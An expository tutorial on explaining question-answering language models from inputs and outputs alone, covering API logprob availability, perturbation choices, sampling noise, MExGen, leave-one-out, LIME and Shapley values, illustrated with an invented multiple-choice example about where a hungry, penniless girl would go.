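# Explaining question-answering language models from their inputs and outputs alone

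## What can be seen from outside a question-answering model

A question-answering language model takes a question as text and returns an answer as text. Explaining it from outside means finding out why it gave a particular answer by changing the question and seeing what happens to the answer. Researchers call this level of access black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but can't see its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) or its gradients (which measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in any of those numbers).

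### What goes in and what comes out

People ask these models questions in several formats. A multiple-choice question lists options, and the model returns one of them, often just its letter. In an invented example, the question is "Mia was hungry, had not eaten all day and had no money. Where would she most likely go?", the options are restaurant, friend's house, bank, library and museum, and the model answers "friend's house". A passage-based question comes with a text, such as a contract or a news story, and the answer is normally a phrase from that text or a short conclusion from it. An open question comes with no options or text. If someone asks where Mia would go without listing any options, the model may write one word or three paragraphs.

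The less restricted an answer's format, the harder it is to tell whether the answer has changed. Mia's question has only five possible answers. For free text, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) count V^L possible outputs in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. Here V is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the model's vocabulary, and L is the length of the answer in tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an answer ten tokens long, there are about 10^47 possible outputs, many of which mean the same thing. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, two replies recommend the same targeted radiation therapy in different words, so comparing only the wording would show a change even though the medical advice is the same.

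### Text alone, or text with probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Suppose the invented model gives "friend's" a probability of 0.84 as the first token, and "house" a probability of 0.95 after "friend's". The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.80.

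Some services give the user these probabilities, usually as logarithms, which programmers call logprobs. Others return only the text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) calls methods that need the probabilities "gray-box" and keeps "black-box" for those that use text alone. By contrast, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) describes the output of a black-box model as a full probability distribution. Both kinds of access fit the definition of black-box access above, but they allow rather different experiments.

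Outsiders should expect the newer commercial models to return only text, without token probabilities (logprobs). In March 2026, a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Two months earlier, another user had reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 returned them with reasoning switched off, but not if the request also demanded a fixed output format. The reasoning settings on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page run from low to max, with no off position, so if the same rule still holds, that model returns no probabilities. The forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them but the later Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, a guide to using its models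 through OpenAI's software, lists the logprobs field as always empty. Much of this evidence comes from individual users' posts, and companies can change their services at any time, so a test request before an experiment would help confirm what a model currently returns.

If a service doesn't report probabilities, an outsider can still estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the replies. Suppose the true probability of "friend's house" is 0.80 and the service samples its replies according to the model's own probabilities. In 100 fresh conversations, that answer will usually appear 72 to 88 times. A sample of 100 is ample for telling 0.80 from 0.20 but barely enough for telling 0.20 from 0.10, where the gap is only about two standard errors, and every new wording of the question needs another 100 requests. Asking once before and once after editing a question isn't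 enough to show the edit's effect because, as Rauba and colleagues point out, two replies to the same input will differ by chance. For open answers, they therefore draw many replies to both the original and edited questions, then check whether replies to the original resemble each other more than they resemble replies to the edited version.

### Why anyone explains from outside

The simplest reason to explain a model from its inputs and outputs is that outsiders often have access to nothing else. Rezaee and colleagues note that most high-performing language models are proprietary and that customers can use them only through a closed interface. Hospitals, courts and regulators have the most reason to question an answer, but they seldom have the model's weights. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a request for legal advice in which the model's reply depends on the person's name, which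 should make no difference. An auditor could discover this dependence just by sending requests.

Explaining a model is difficult even with full access to it. Jack Lindsey of the AI developer Anthropic reports that the company's interpretability team long pursued a complete account of a model's mechanisms, found this difficult, and has turned to work more immediately useful for AI safety (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*).

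Experiments on the input also help show which information a model uses. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) distinguishes this from the information a model encodes, citing Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy's finding that language models encode grammatical features such as tense and number even when these are irrelevant to the task. Finding information inside a model therefore does not show that the answer depended on it. Deleting "had no money" from the Mia question comes closer to showing that. If the answer changes to "restaurant", the model was using those words, or was at least sensitive to losing them.

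### Black-box and model-agnostic are different things

"Black-box" describes what the person explaining a model can look at, while "model-agnostic" describes how widely a method applies. A model-agnostic method can be applied unchanged to models with different architectures, or internal designs. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly define a model-agnostic method as one whose implementation does not depend on the model it explains, but they then add that such methods work on any black box "without 'opening it'", which starts to merge the two ideas.

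Whether a method needs access to a model's internals is separate from how many models it can explain. Integrated Gradients, which *LIME-LLM* (2026) rightly classes as white-box, needs that access because it scores each part of the input from the model's gradients, yet it works on practically any neural network that has gradients to compute. The tool that Rezaee and colleagues built needs only text from the model under study. Their training recipe would work for any model, but each finished tool is trained on one model's replies and explains only that model.

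Every method that changes the input and reads only the output is black-box. Most such methods are also model-agnostic, because little in them could depend on the architecture, but a model-agnostic method is not necessarily black-box.

### The Mia question in numbers

An explanation of why the model chose a friend's house for Mia is a local explanation, because it covers one answer to one input. Finding out whether the model generally chooses friends over restaurants when money is short would require a global explanation, which covers its overall behaviour.

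To get a local explanation, someone first has to divide the question into units, which are parts of the input that are kept or changed as a whole. The Mia question has three convenient units: h (hungry), e (had not eaten all day) and m (had no money). Rauba and colleagues use single tokens as units, while Rezaee and colleagues prefer whole sentences because they consider a word ambiguous until a sentence gives it a context.

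A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, such as deleting "had no money", made to see how it affects the output. *TRUE* (2026) lists tokens, stretches of context and whole prompts among the things researchers remove or replace.

The value function, v(S), is the number read from the model's output when only the units in the set S are kept. Here the number is the probability of "friend's house". Three units give eight possible sets, and since the example is an invented one, so are all the values:

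| Units kept, S | What the model reads before the question | v(S), invented |
|---|---|---|
| none | (nothing) | 0.20 |
| h | Mia was hungry. | 0.10 |
| e | Mia had not eaten all day. | 0.10 |
| m | Mia had no money. | 0.20 |
| h, e | Mia was hungry and had not eaten all day. | 0.10 |
| h, m | Mia was hungry and had no money. | 0.80 |
| e, m | Mia had not eaten all day and had no money. | 0.80 |
| h, e, m | Mia was hungry, had not eaten all day and had no money. | 0.80 |

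With no facts, the model gives "friend's house" a probability of 0.20, the same as random guessing among five options. Hunger alone lowers this to 0.10, presumably because a hungry person who may well have money goes to a restaurant. Having no money (m) has no effect by itself, but combined with either sign of hunger (h or e), it raises the probability to 0.80. Adding the other sign of hunger then changes nothing, so h and e are interchangeable.

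This pattern can make attribution scores misleading. An attribution score measures how much one unit contributed to the answer. One simple way to compute it is to delete the unit from the full question and record the fall in v. Deleting m lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10, so m scores 0.70. Deleting either h or e alone leaves it at 0.80, so each scores zero, even though deleting both lowers it to 0.20. The scores therefore miss the effect of hunger on the answer. Other methods, including LIME and Shapley values, use more rows of the table and attribute part of the answer to hunger.

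### When an explanation is a good one

A researcher can fit a surrogate instead of scoring units one by one. A surrogate is a simple function that approximates the model's outputs on perturbed versions of one input. For the Mia question, a very simple surrogate would predict 0.80 if m is kept and 0.10 otherwise.

Fidelity is how well a surrogate predicts the model's outputs on perturbed inputs. The surrogate here matches six of the eight rows exactly, but it is off by 0.10 when no units are kept and by 0.60 when only m is kept. Its fidelity depends on which rows the researcher checks, because it matches the full question and all three versions with a single deletion exactly. A better surrogate predicts 0.80 when m is kept along with h or e, and 0.15 otherwise. It is never off by more than 0.05.

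Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually determined the model's answer. The simpler surrogate suggests the explanation "The model chose the friend's house because Mia had no money." This is only partly faithful, since having no money affected the answer only in combination with hunger. Lyu and colleagues, like many other researchers, treat fidelity as another name for faithfulness. The Mia numbers are a reason to distinguish the two, because a surrogate can predict every output someone checked and still leave out half of what mattered. Lyu and colleagues also concede that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, so in practice researchers define it by whichever test they run, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important.

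Looking at a model only from outside limits how faithful an explanation can be. Lyu and colleagues observe that two systems, such as two sorting algorithms, can return identical outputs for every input and still work quite differently inside. A method that uses only inputs and outputs has to give both systems the same explanation. It can show that hunger and lack of money together affected the answer, but not whether the model represented a penniless person looking for a meal or matched a familiar pattern of words, if both processes would produce the same eight numbers.

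Plausibility is how far an explanation agrees with what people find convincing or would themselves have marked. "She can't pay, and a friend will feed her" is highly plausible, and would be just as plausible if the model had picked the friend's house because it was second in the list. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with a printout of all a model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but not plausible. At the other extreme, asking people for their own reasons and presenting those as the model's would give a highly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

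A misleading explanation can do harm by hiding a model's bias. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to place very little attention on words such as "he" and "she", while its predictions still depended on gender. Attention is an internal weighting that people often read as importance, so the model would have looked unbiased to a user who checked its attention weights.

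An implausible explanation is no easier to judge. If a method reported that the Mia answer depended mostly on the word "all", the method might be wrong, or the model might really have relied on that word. Being surprised by the explanation doesn't help the reader tell which.

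## Choosing the output to score and the input to change

The eight values in the Mia table depend on decisions made before the first request. Each value is the probability of "friend's house", the units are three facts, and removing a fact means deleting it. Other decisions could have led to a different explanation of the same model.

### Scoring a multiple-choice answer

If the prompt asks for a letter, the simplest score is the probability of the letter of the option being scored. "Friend's house" is option B, so v would be the probability that the reply is "B". Because the answer is one token, a long option has no disadvantage against a short one. But the score also reflects any tendency to answer B, or to choose the second option, regardless of the question.

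Scoring the option's text avoids relying on its letter, but the score then depends on the text's length. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so "the house of a friend from school" would probably score lower than "friend's house" even if the model treated them as the same place. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens reduces this problem. For "friend's house", the invented token probabilities of 0.84 and 0.95 give an average of (ln 0.84 + ln 0.95) / 2, or about −0.11.

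A margin is the answer's probability minus that of its strongest rival. Suppose, in an invented example, that deleting "had no money" from the question raises the probability of "restaurant" from 0.12 to 0.82. The margin of "friend's house" then falls from 0.68 to −0.72, and the change of sign shows that the answer has changed. The probability of "friend's house" alone can't always show this, because 0.35 may or may not be the highest of five probabilities. It is safer to choose the rival in advance, because otherwise one deletion may be measured against "restaurant" and the next against "bank".

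The scale of the score also matters. A drop in probability from 0.80 to 0.40 is four times as large as a drop from 0.20 to 0.10, but the two drops are equal in log probability because each halves the probability.

### Which services return the probabilities

All of these scores need token probabilities, and OpenAI has the clearest official documentation on when it returns them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra does not support log probabilities. For the other GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, which implies that they still return probabilities with reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol does not accept it. The changelog entry for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, does not make clear whether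 they support log probabilities.

Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but seems to have withdrawn them since. A developer in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until the day of the post and then began to fail. In J_Kvt's thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, an unidentified respondent wrote that this was intended and that "3.X models" no longer return log probabilities. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 does. According to Anthropic's compatibility guide, its models do not return them.

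A service that returns probabilities may still leave out the one needed. Once an edit makes the model answer "restaurant", the score for "friend's house" is the probability of a token that the model didn't choose. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the technical reference for its main interface, has a field for such alternatives beside each token, but requests for them can fail. In one user's tests, reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2 produced a server error when asked for two or more. If "B" drops off the end of the list, an outsider learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed.

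### How much noise sampling adds

When only the reply text is available, the score is the share of repeated replies that give the answer. If the true share is p and an outsider draws n independent replies, the standard error of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true share of 0.80, the standard error is 0.08 with 25 replies and 0.04 with 100, so halving it takes four times as many requests.

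An attribution score is the difference between two such shares, and both are noisy. The drop from 0.20 to 0.10 with hunger alone is barely detectable with 100 samples of each wording, and with 25 it is only one standard error of the difference. A drop from 0.80 to 0.75 takes about 560 samples of each wording to reach two standard errors, and even then the measured drop would be smaller than that about half the time.

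Every comparison reuses the original question, so it makes sense to sample more answers to it than to any edited version. Testing many units also produces false positives. Even if no unit matters, testing 20 of them at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about one "significant" effect.

A ranking of units by effect always puts some unit first, even if none of the effects is real. Rauba and colleagues list the five words with the largest effects in a clinical prompt, and none of the five effects is statistically significant. They also found that the agreement between the word rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated at small sample sizes and settled as they drew more replies.

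The observed share also depends on the service's sampling settings. When reasoning is on, OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't accept custom values for temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its choices, or for top_p, which cuts off the least likely tokens. A user in the GPT-5.2 thread reported that OpenAI's interface had previously rejected any top_p other than 0.98. With a cutoff like that, repeated sampling might never produce an answer that has a probability of 0.01.

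### When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model first writes a text z, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and then the answer y. The probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning that the model might have written:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer is P(y | x, z), which depends on the reasoning z produced in that run. If that reasoning ends "so she would go to a friend's house", the model is almost certain to give that answer. The probability could be 0.99 even if 20 runs in 100 would end with the restaurant instead. For reasoning models, the share of repeated runs that give an answer is therefore a better score than its probability, even where probabilities are available.

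It is also expensive. Running each of the eight Mia wordings 100 times, at 1,000 tokens per run, takes 800,000 tokens. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI lists for GPT-6.1 Sol, explaining one answer to a one-sentence question costs $8. Deleting each sentence of a 50-sentence contract in turn would cost about $51 at the same rate, plus the cost of sending the contract 5,100 times. Switching reasoning off is much cheaper and may make the probabilities available again, but the explanation then applies to a different way of answering, which may rely on other parts of the question.

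Someone who wants to know why the model chose the friend's house should score only the final answer. Scoring the whole text is useful for finding out what shaped the argument, but it adds noise, because the model may mention hunger in one run and not in the next while giving the same answer. The reasoning may also be unavailable. OpenAI's interface, for example, can return the reasoning tokens in encrypted form, which a developer can pass back to the model but can't read.

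### Turning free text into a number: MExGen

Sampling replies and counting them works when the answers are few and short. For longer answers, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, a method for explaining models that answer questions about a document or summarize it.

MExGen first needs a function that turns the model's output into a number. When probabilities are available, this function is the average log probability of the original answer's tokens, given the altered document. The researchers chose log probabilities partly because they tend to respond more linearly to changes in the input. They also needed probabilities for tokens that had become very unlikely after the document was altered, and a short list of the most likely tokens might have left these out. For IBM's Granite 3.3, they used a setting that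 returns the probabilities of tokens in the input, so they could score any answer by sending it with the document.

When a model returns only text, MExGen has it answer again from the altered document and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. One function compares the embeddings of the two answers, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. BERTScore makes a similar comparison token by token. BARTScore uses the probability that a second language model would write the original answer after reading the new one, and another function estimates whether one answer logically follows from the other. If someone asked the Mia question without answer options, "at a friend's place" should score as close to "friend's house" on all four measures. Similarity scores can mislead, though, because "not at a friend's house" shares nearly all its words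 with the original answer but means the opposite.

Next, MExGen splits the document into sentences and scores each one. It then divides the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores everything again. This gives fine detail on the highest-scoring sentences without using requests to score parts of the others.

To limit queries to the model, the researchers used only algorithms whose query count grows in proportion to the number of units, d. Leave-one-out deletes each unit in turn. C-LIME, their version of LIME, uses about five or ten altered documents per unit and never drops more than two or three units at once, whereas LIME by default uses thousands regardless of length. L-SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, drops a unit only together with its near neighbours.

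IBM's *MExGen for Question Answering* demonstrates the procedure on a paragraph about Beyoncé's films, from which IBM removed the title of one film. When asked which 2003 movie she starred in, the model Flan-T5-Large answered "musical comedy". L-SHAP gave the sentence describing that film a score of 5.44, and no other sentence scored above 0.05. Within that sentence, "comedy" scored 3.00, "musical" 2.66 and "2003" 1.78. The explanation is informative even though the answer is wrong, because it shows that the model gave a description of the film instead of a title.

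The first pass used 33 versions of the paragraph to score 6 units, and the second used 249 to score 30. Both counts equal 9d − 21, where d is the number of units, so the number of versions grows linearly with d. Scoring all of the roughly 140 words at once would have taken more than 1,200 versions. The word scores for the key sentence add up to about 9.4, far more than the 5.44 for the whole sentence, probably because losing either "musical" or "comedy" is enough to spoil the answer. Word scores and sentence scores therefore aren't directly comparable.

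To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked parts of each document until a fifth of its tokens were gone, and measured how far the output moved from the original. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, MExGen's three algorithms scored between 54.9 and 57.0 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 38.5 for PartitionSHAP, an existing tool. The gap was much smaller with Flan-T5-Large, where MExGen's algorithms scored between 60.2 and 62.7 and PartitionSHAP scored 58.8. Across eight pairings of model and dataset, most of them summarization, PartitionSHAP scored highest in only one, by 33.2 to 32.1. Leave-one-out, the simplest of MExGen's algorithms, came within 2.5 points of the best on both question-answering tests. MExGen also computes its scores by deleting text, so a test that replaced words might have given different gaps.

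On SQuAD, the rankings from the text-only functions had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.47 with the rankings from log probabilities, where 1 would mean the same order. The text-only functions agreed far more with one another, with correlations of 0.70 or above. For anyone who has only the model's text, agreement between two of these functions is therefore weak evidence that either has found what changed the model's probabilities.

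People's ratings differed from the automated test results. The researchers showed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company news summaries with the important passages highlighted. Fifty-seven per cent of the practitioners thought the BERTScore version explained the summary better, and 35 per cent chose the log-probability version. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the automated tests. The researchers suggest that explanations may sometimes be just as good with text-only access, but the study measured how convincing the highlights looked, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and it did not test question answering.

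### Words, phrases or sentences

MExGen's move from sentences to words is a compromise in an older argument about which of the two to remove. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) argued for removing sentences in *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, at a time when most tools deleted single words. They removed either a random sentence or the same number of random words from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. BERT, a language model from 2018, represented the passages with missing words quite differently from normal text. The distance between the two sets of representations was 8.6, compared with 4.1 for missing sentences. A model's answers to inputs unlike the text it learned from, called off-distribution inputs, may reveal little about how it handles normal ones.

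Their other objection was the number of combinations. The SQuAD passages averaged 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, which makes about 2.8 × 10^41 possible sets of words but only about 34 sets of sentences. With ten samples for each explanation, their sentence method scored 90.5 on finding the most important sentence in a question-answering test, and LIME, working with words, scored 38.5. LIME reached 69.9 with 100 samples. Because the task was to find a sentence, it suited a method that scores sentences. The number of combinations doesn't depend on the model, but the distances were measured on BERT and may not hold for today's models, which may cope better with broken text.

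Splitting the Mia question by sentence doesn't help, because all its facts are in one sentence. Splitting it into single words would give 12 units and 4,096 combinations instead of eight, and some of the deletions would be misleading. Without "no", Mia "had money", and without "not", she "had eaten all day". These deletions reverse a fact, so their scores don't measure the effect of removing it. The Mia table uses phrases such as "had no money" because they keep the negation with what it negates.

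Prompts often also contain worked examples, which are solved questions that show the model what kind of answer to give. It is natural to remove or replace each example as a whole, with its question and answer together. Removing one also shortens the prompt, may change which example comes last, and shifts the balance of letters among the sample answers. If three of four examples have the answer B and one of them is removed, the score for "friend's house" (option B) may fall because fewer sample answers are B. Replacing the example with another whose answer is B helps separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the example's content.

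### Options and their order

In a multiple-choice question, the options are part of the input, and the model may respond to their wording and position as well as to the facts. Deleting an option changes the score even if the remaining options keep their proportions, because their probabilities must still add up to one. On the full Mia question, "friend's house" has a probability of 0.80 and "restaurant" has 0.12. If "restaurant" is deleted and the other options keep their proportions, "friend's house" rises to 0.80 / 0.88, or about 0.91. Only a value different from 0.91 would show that "restaurant" had affected how the model compared the other options.

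Changing one option at a time tests how wording affects the model's answer. "Restaurant" might become "soup kitchen", which serves food to people without money. If the model then switched to that option, this would support the explanation that it chooses places where food is free. Changing "friend's house" to "home of a friend" should make little difference. A large difference would suggest that the model was relying on a familiar phrase.

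Five options can be ordered in 120 ways, but five rotations are enough to put every option in every position once. If moving "friend's house" from second place to last lowered its probability from 0.80 to 0.68 (an invented figure), position would matter more than hunger alone, which has an effect of 0.10. Anyone who reshuffled the options between edits could then mistake the effect of position for the effect of a fact. The order should either stay fixed or go through the same rotations for every wording. Rotating needs no extra requests when replies are sampled, because 100 samples in one order can be replaced by 20 in each of the five rotations.

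The separate results are worth keeping because different behaviours can produce the same average. If a model with no facts to go on always answers A, "friend's house" scores 1 in one of the five rotations and 0 in the other four, for an average of 0.20. A model that guesses evenly among the options also averages 0.20, the value in the first row of the Mia table. Relabelling the options, for example so that the first is E, can show whether the model prefers the letter A or the first position. Rotation alone can't show this because A always stays first.

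### Ways of changing a unit

The perturbation operator is the rule for changing a unit. The table applies six operators to "had no money":

| Operator | The Mia text afterwards | What it preserves | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Mia was hungry and had not eaten all day. | The other facts, in normal English | The length; the model may now assume that she has money |
| Mask token | Mia was hungry, had not eaten all day and ____. | The place of the missing fact | Normal text; the gap invites a guess |
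| Neutral filler | Mia was hungry, had not eaten all day and had brown hair. | Grammar and length | Relevance; the sentence now makes an odd point |
| Words from another model | Mia was hungry, had not eaten all day and had no cash. | Fluency | Possibly nothing, since the second model has put the fact back |
| Text from another example | Mia was hungry, had not eaten all day and the museum shut at five. | Natural wording within the new piece | Coherence; it also mentions one of the options |
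| Paraphrase | Mia was hungry, had not eaten all day and was broke. | The fact itself | Only the wording |

Even deleting words usually requires a small repair to the sentence. Deleting only the three words would leave "had not eaten all day and", so the Mia table uses a slightly rewritten sentence. With thousands of automatic deletions, nobody makes these repairs, and the model has to respond to broken sentences.

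A mask suits models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in masked words. Gaps in a chat model's training text are more likely to have come from exercises, so the model may treat Mia's gap as a blank to complete. Filler and borrowed text avoid the gap but add information, so it's sensible to try several replacements and average the results.

There is little evidence that it helps to have another model propose the replacement words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues masked words and had BERT fill the gaps with different ones, but saw no measurable benefit over replacing them with an empty string. Rauba and colleagues instead swap each token for its nearest neighbours among word embeddings, to keep each change small. They acknowledge that reliable neighbours are hard to find and that some are further away than others. Words with opposite meanings are also often close together in such embeddings,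 so "hungry" could become "full", which would be a large change in what the input says about Mia.

Unlike the other operators, paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on how a fact is worded. If replacing "had no money" with "was broke" leaves the score unchanged, the answer probably doesn't depend on the exact words, but it may still depend on the fact. Paraphrases are most useful for checking the results of the other operators. If rewording a fact moves the score by 0.10, a drop of 0.10 after deleting it is only weak evidence that the answer depends on that fact.

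The operator also determines what the original input is compared with. Deletion compares a Mia who has no money with one whose finances are unknown. A counterfactual edit such as "had plenty of money" compares her with a rich Mia, and would probably lower the score of "friend's house" further. The choice of operator can even change which explanation passes a test of faithfulness, so attribution scores mean little unless their author names the operator.

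| Choice | Situation that favours it |
|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | Multiple choice, reasoning off, probabilities available |
| Average log probability of the answer's text | Options without letters, or free text from a model that can score any given answer |
| Margin over a named rival | Two options are close, or the question is what flips the answer |
| Share of repeated replies | Only text comes back, or the model reasons first |
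| Similarity to the original answer | Long free-text answers without probabilities |
| Sentences first, then words | Long documents |
| Phrases | Short questions, especially ones with negations |
| Options rotated through every position | Any multiple-choice question |
| Deletion | The text still reads normally without the unit |
| Several fillers or replacements, averaged | Deletion would leave broken sentences |
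| Paraphrase | Checking whether the wording matters, apart from the fact |

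## Scoring each part of a question

Once someone has chosen what to score and how to change the input, they must turn the model's outputs into one number for each unit. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values are common ways to do this. All three can use the eight invented values in the Mia table, but they give three different sets of attribution scores.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out measures how far the answer's score falls when one unit is missing from an otherwise complete question.

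1. Score the full question to get v(all).
2. Delete unit i, keep everything else, and score the result to get v(all without i).
3. Subtract: score of i = v(all) − v(all without i).
4. Put unit i back and repeat with the next one.

On the Mia table, this again gives 0 for h and e and 0.70 for m. The scores don't reflect the effect of hunger because the calculation uses only four of the eight rows, and leaves out the row in which Mia merely has no money. This can happen whenever a text repeats information. For example, if a contract states its end date in three clauses, deleting any one of them may change nothing.

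A leave-one-out score has the advantage of being simply an experimental result, the change anyone would see after deleting those words from that question.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate to the model's outputs on many perturbed inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. One example was a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94 per cent of the test posts right. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism category.

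LIME works as follows:

1. Draw N random sets of units to keep.
2. Score each set S to get v(S).
3. Give each set a weight for its closeness to the full question: π(S) = exp(−D(S)² / σ²), where D is the distance from the full question and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Using at most K units, find the intercept b and the unit weights w that minimize Σ π(S) × (v(S) − b − Σ wᵢ)², where the inner sum covers the units in S.
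5. Report wᵢ as the score of unit i.

The simplest version for Mia uses all eight sets once, with equal weights and no limit on the number of units. Each unit's score is then the average of v over the four sets that contain it, minus the average over the four that don't. For h, that is 0.45 − 0.325 = 0.125, and e gets the same. For m it is 0.65 − 0.125 = 0.525. The intercept is 0.

This surrogate has an R² of 0.74, so it accounts for 74 per cent of the variation among the eight values. Its largest error is on the set containing only m, where it predicts 0.525 instead of the table's 0.20. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. Mia could use the 0.74 as a warning that the surrogate is missing something.

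Closeness weights make the surrogate fit better near the original question and worse further away. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which here is D = 1 − √(k/3) for a set of k units. If σ is 0.25, the full question has a weight of 1, a question with one unit missing has 0.58, and one with only one unit left has 0.06. The empty set, at a distance of 1, has practically none. The scores change to about 0.065 for h and e and 0.71 for m. As σ gets smaller, only the full question and the three single deletions keep significant weight, and LIME's scores approach the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and 0.70. The score for hunger therefore depends heavily on σ, which is a setting of the explanation method, not of the model.

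The limit K penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K units with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so pushes small ones to zero. They then refit the surrogate on those units alone. With K = 1, the explanation for Mia would contain just "had no money", and R² would fall only from 0.74 to 0.67. With K = 2, h and e would tie for second place, and the choice of which to include would have nothing to do with the model. A short list is easier to read than 30 weights, but a unit missing from it may still have had an effect.

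Repeated runs of LIME can differ because step 1 is random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty, although Ribeiro and colleagues had considered the method fairly robust to it because of the closeness weights. The Mia example shows how much a single row can matter. If a run drew every set except the one containing only m, the equal-weight fit would give h and e −0.04 each and m 0.69, so hunger would appear to count slightly against the friend's house. That fit would have an R² of 0.995, so the run would look the most trustworthy even though it missed the most informative row. Repeating the run with new random sets, and testing each surrogate on sets it was not fitted to, would help catch this problem.

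### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of a family of explanation methods called SHAP. For a question with n units, the score of unit i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of units in it. The factorials are easier to understand as an average over orders:

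1. List every order in which the units could join an empty question.
2. For each order, add the units one at a time and record how much v changes when unit i joins.
3. Average those changes over all the orders.

Mia's three units can be added in six orders. Adding h lowers v from 0.20 to 0.10 in the two orders where h comes first. It changes nothing in the two where h comes last, or in the one where h comes after e but before m. In the remaining order, where h comes after m but before e, it raises v from 0.20 to 0.80. The score for h is the average of these changes, (−0.10 − 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.60) / 6, or about 0.067, and e gets the same score. Adding m (having no money) changes nothing in the two orders where m comes first and raises v by 0.70 in the other four, for an average of about 0.467. The three scores add up to 0.60, the difference between v for the full question (0.80) and the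 empty one (0.20).

Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that consist of a base value plus one score per unit, and prove that only Shapley values satisfy three axioms:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the model's output on the full input. For Mia, 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80. The leave-one-out scores would give 0.90 with the same base value, and the equal-weight LIME surrogate predicts 0.775.
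- Missingness: anything absent from the original input scores zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a unit adds at least as much as before to every set, the unit's score doesn't fall.

These axioms make Shapley values a principled way to divide up the 0.60, but they don't show that it should be divided up. Scores that add up to a total are little help to someone who wants to know which deletion would change the answer.

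Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, gets Shapley values from a regression like LIME's. It has no limit on the number of units, and its weights are:

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, so in practice the surrogate has to match the model's output exactly on both. With three units, the six sets in between each have a weight of 1/3. For Mia, Kernel SHAP is therefore the equal-weight LIME fit with two added constraints, an intercept of 0.20 and scores that sum to 0.60. Those constraints alone lower the score for hunger from 0.125 to 0.067.

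For a 30-word question, Kernel SHAP gives a set of one word, or of 29 words, about 40 million times as much weight as a set of 15. LIME also favours nearly complete questions, but Kernel SHAP gives just as much weight to nearly empty ones, which are the least like normal text.

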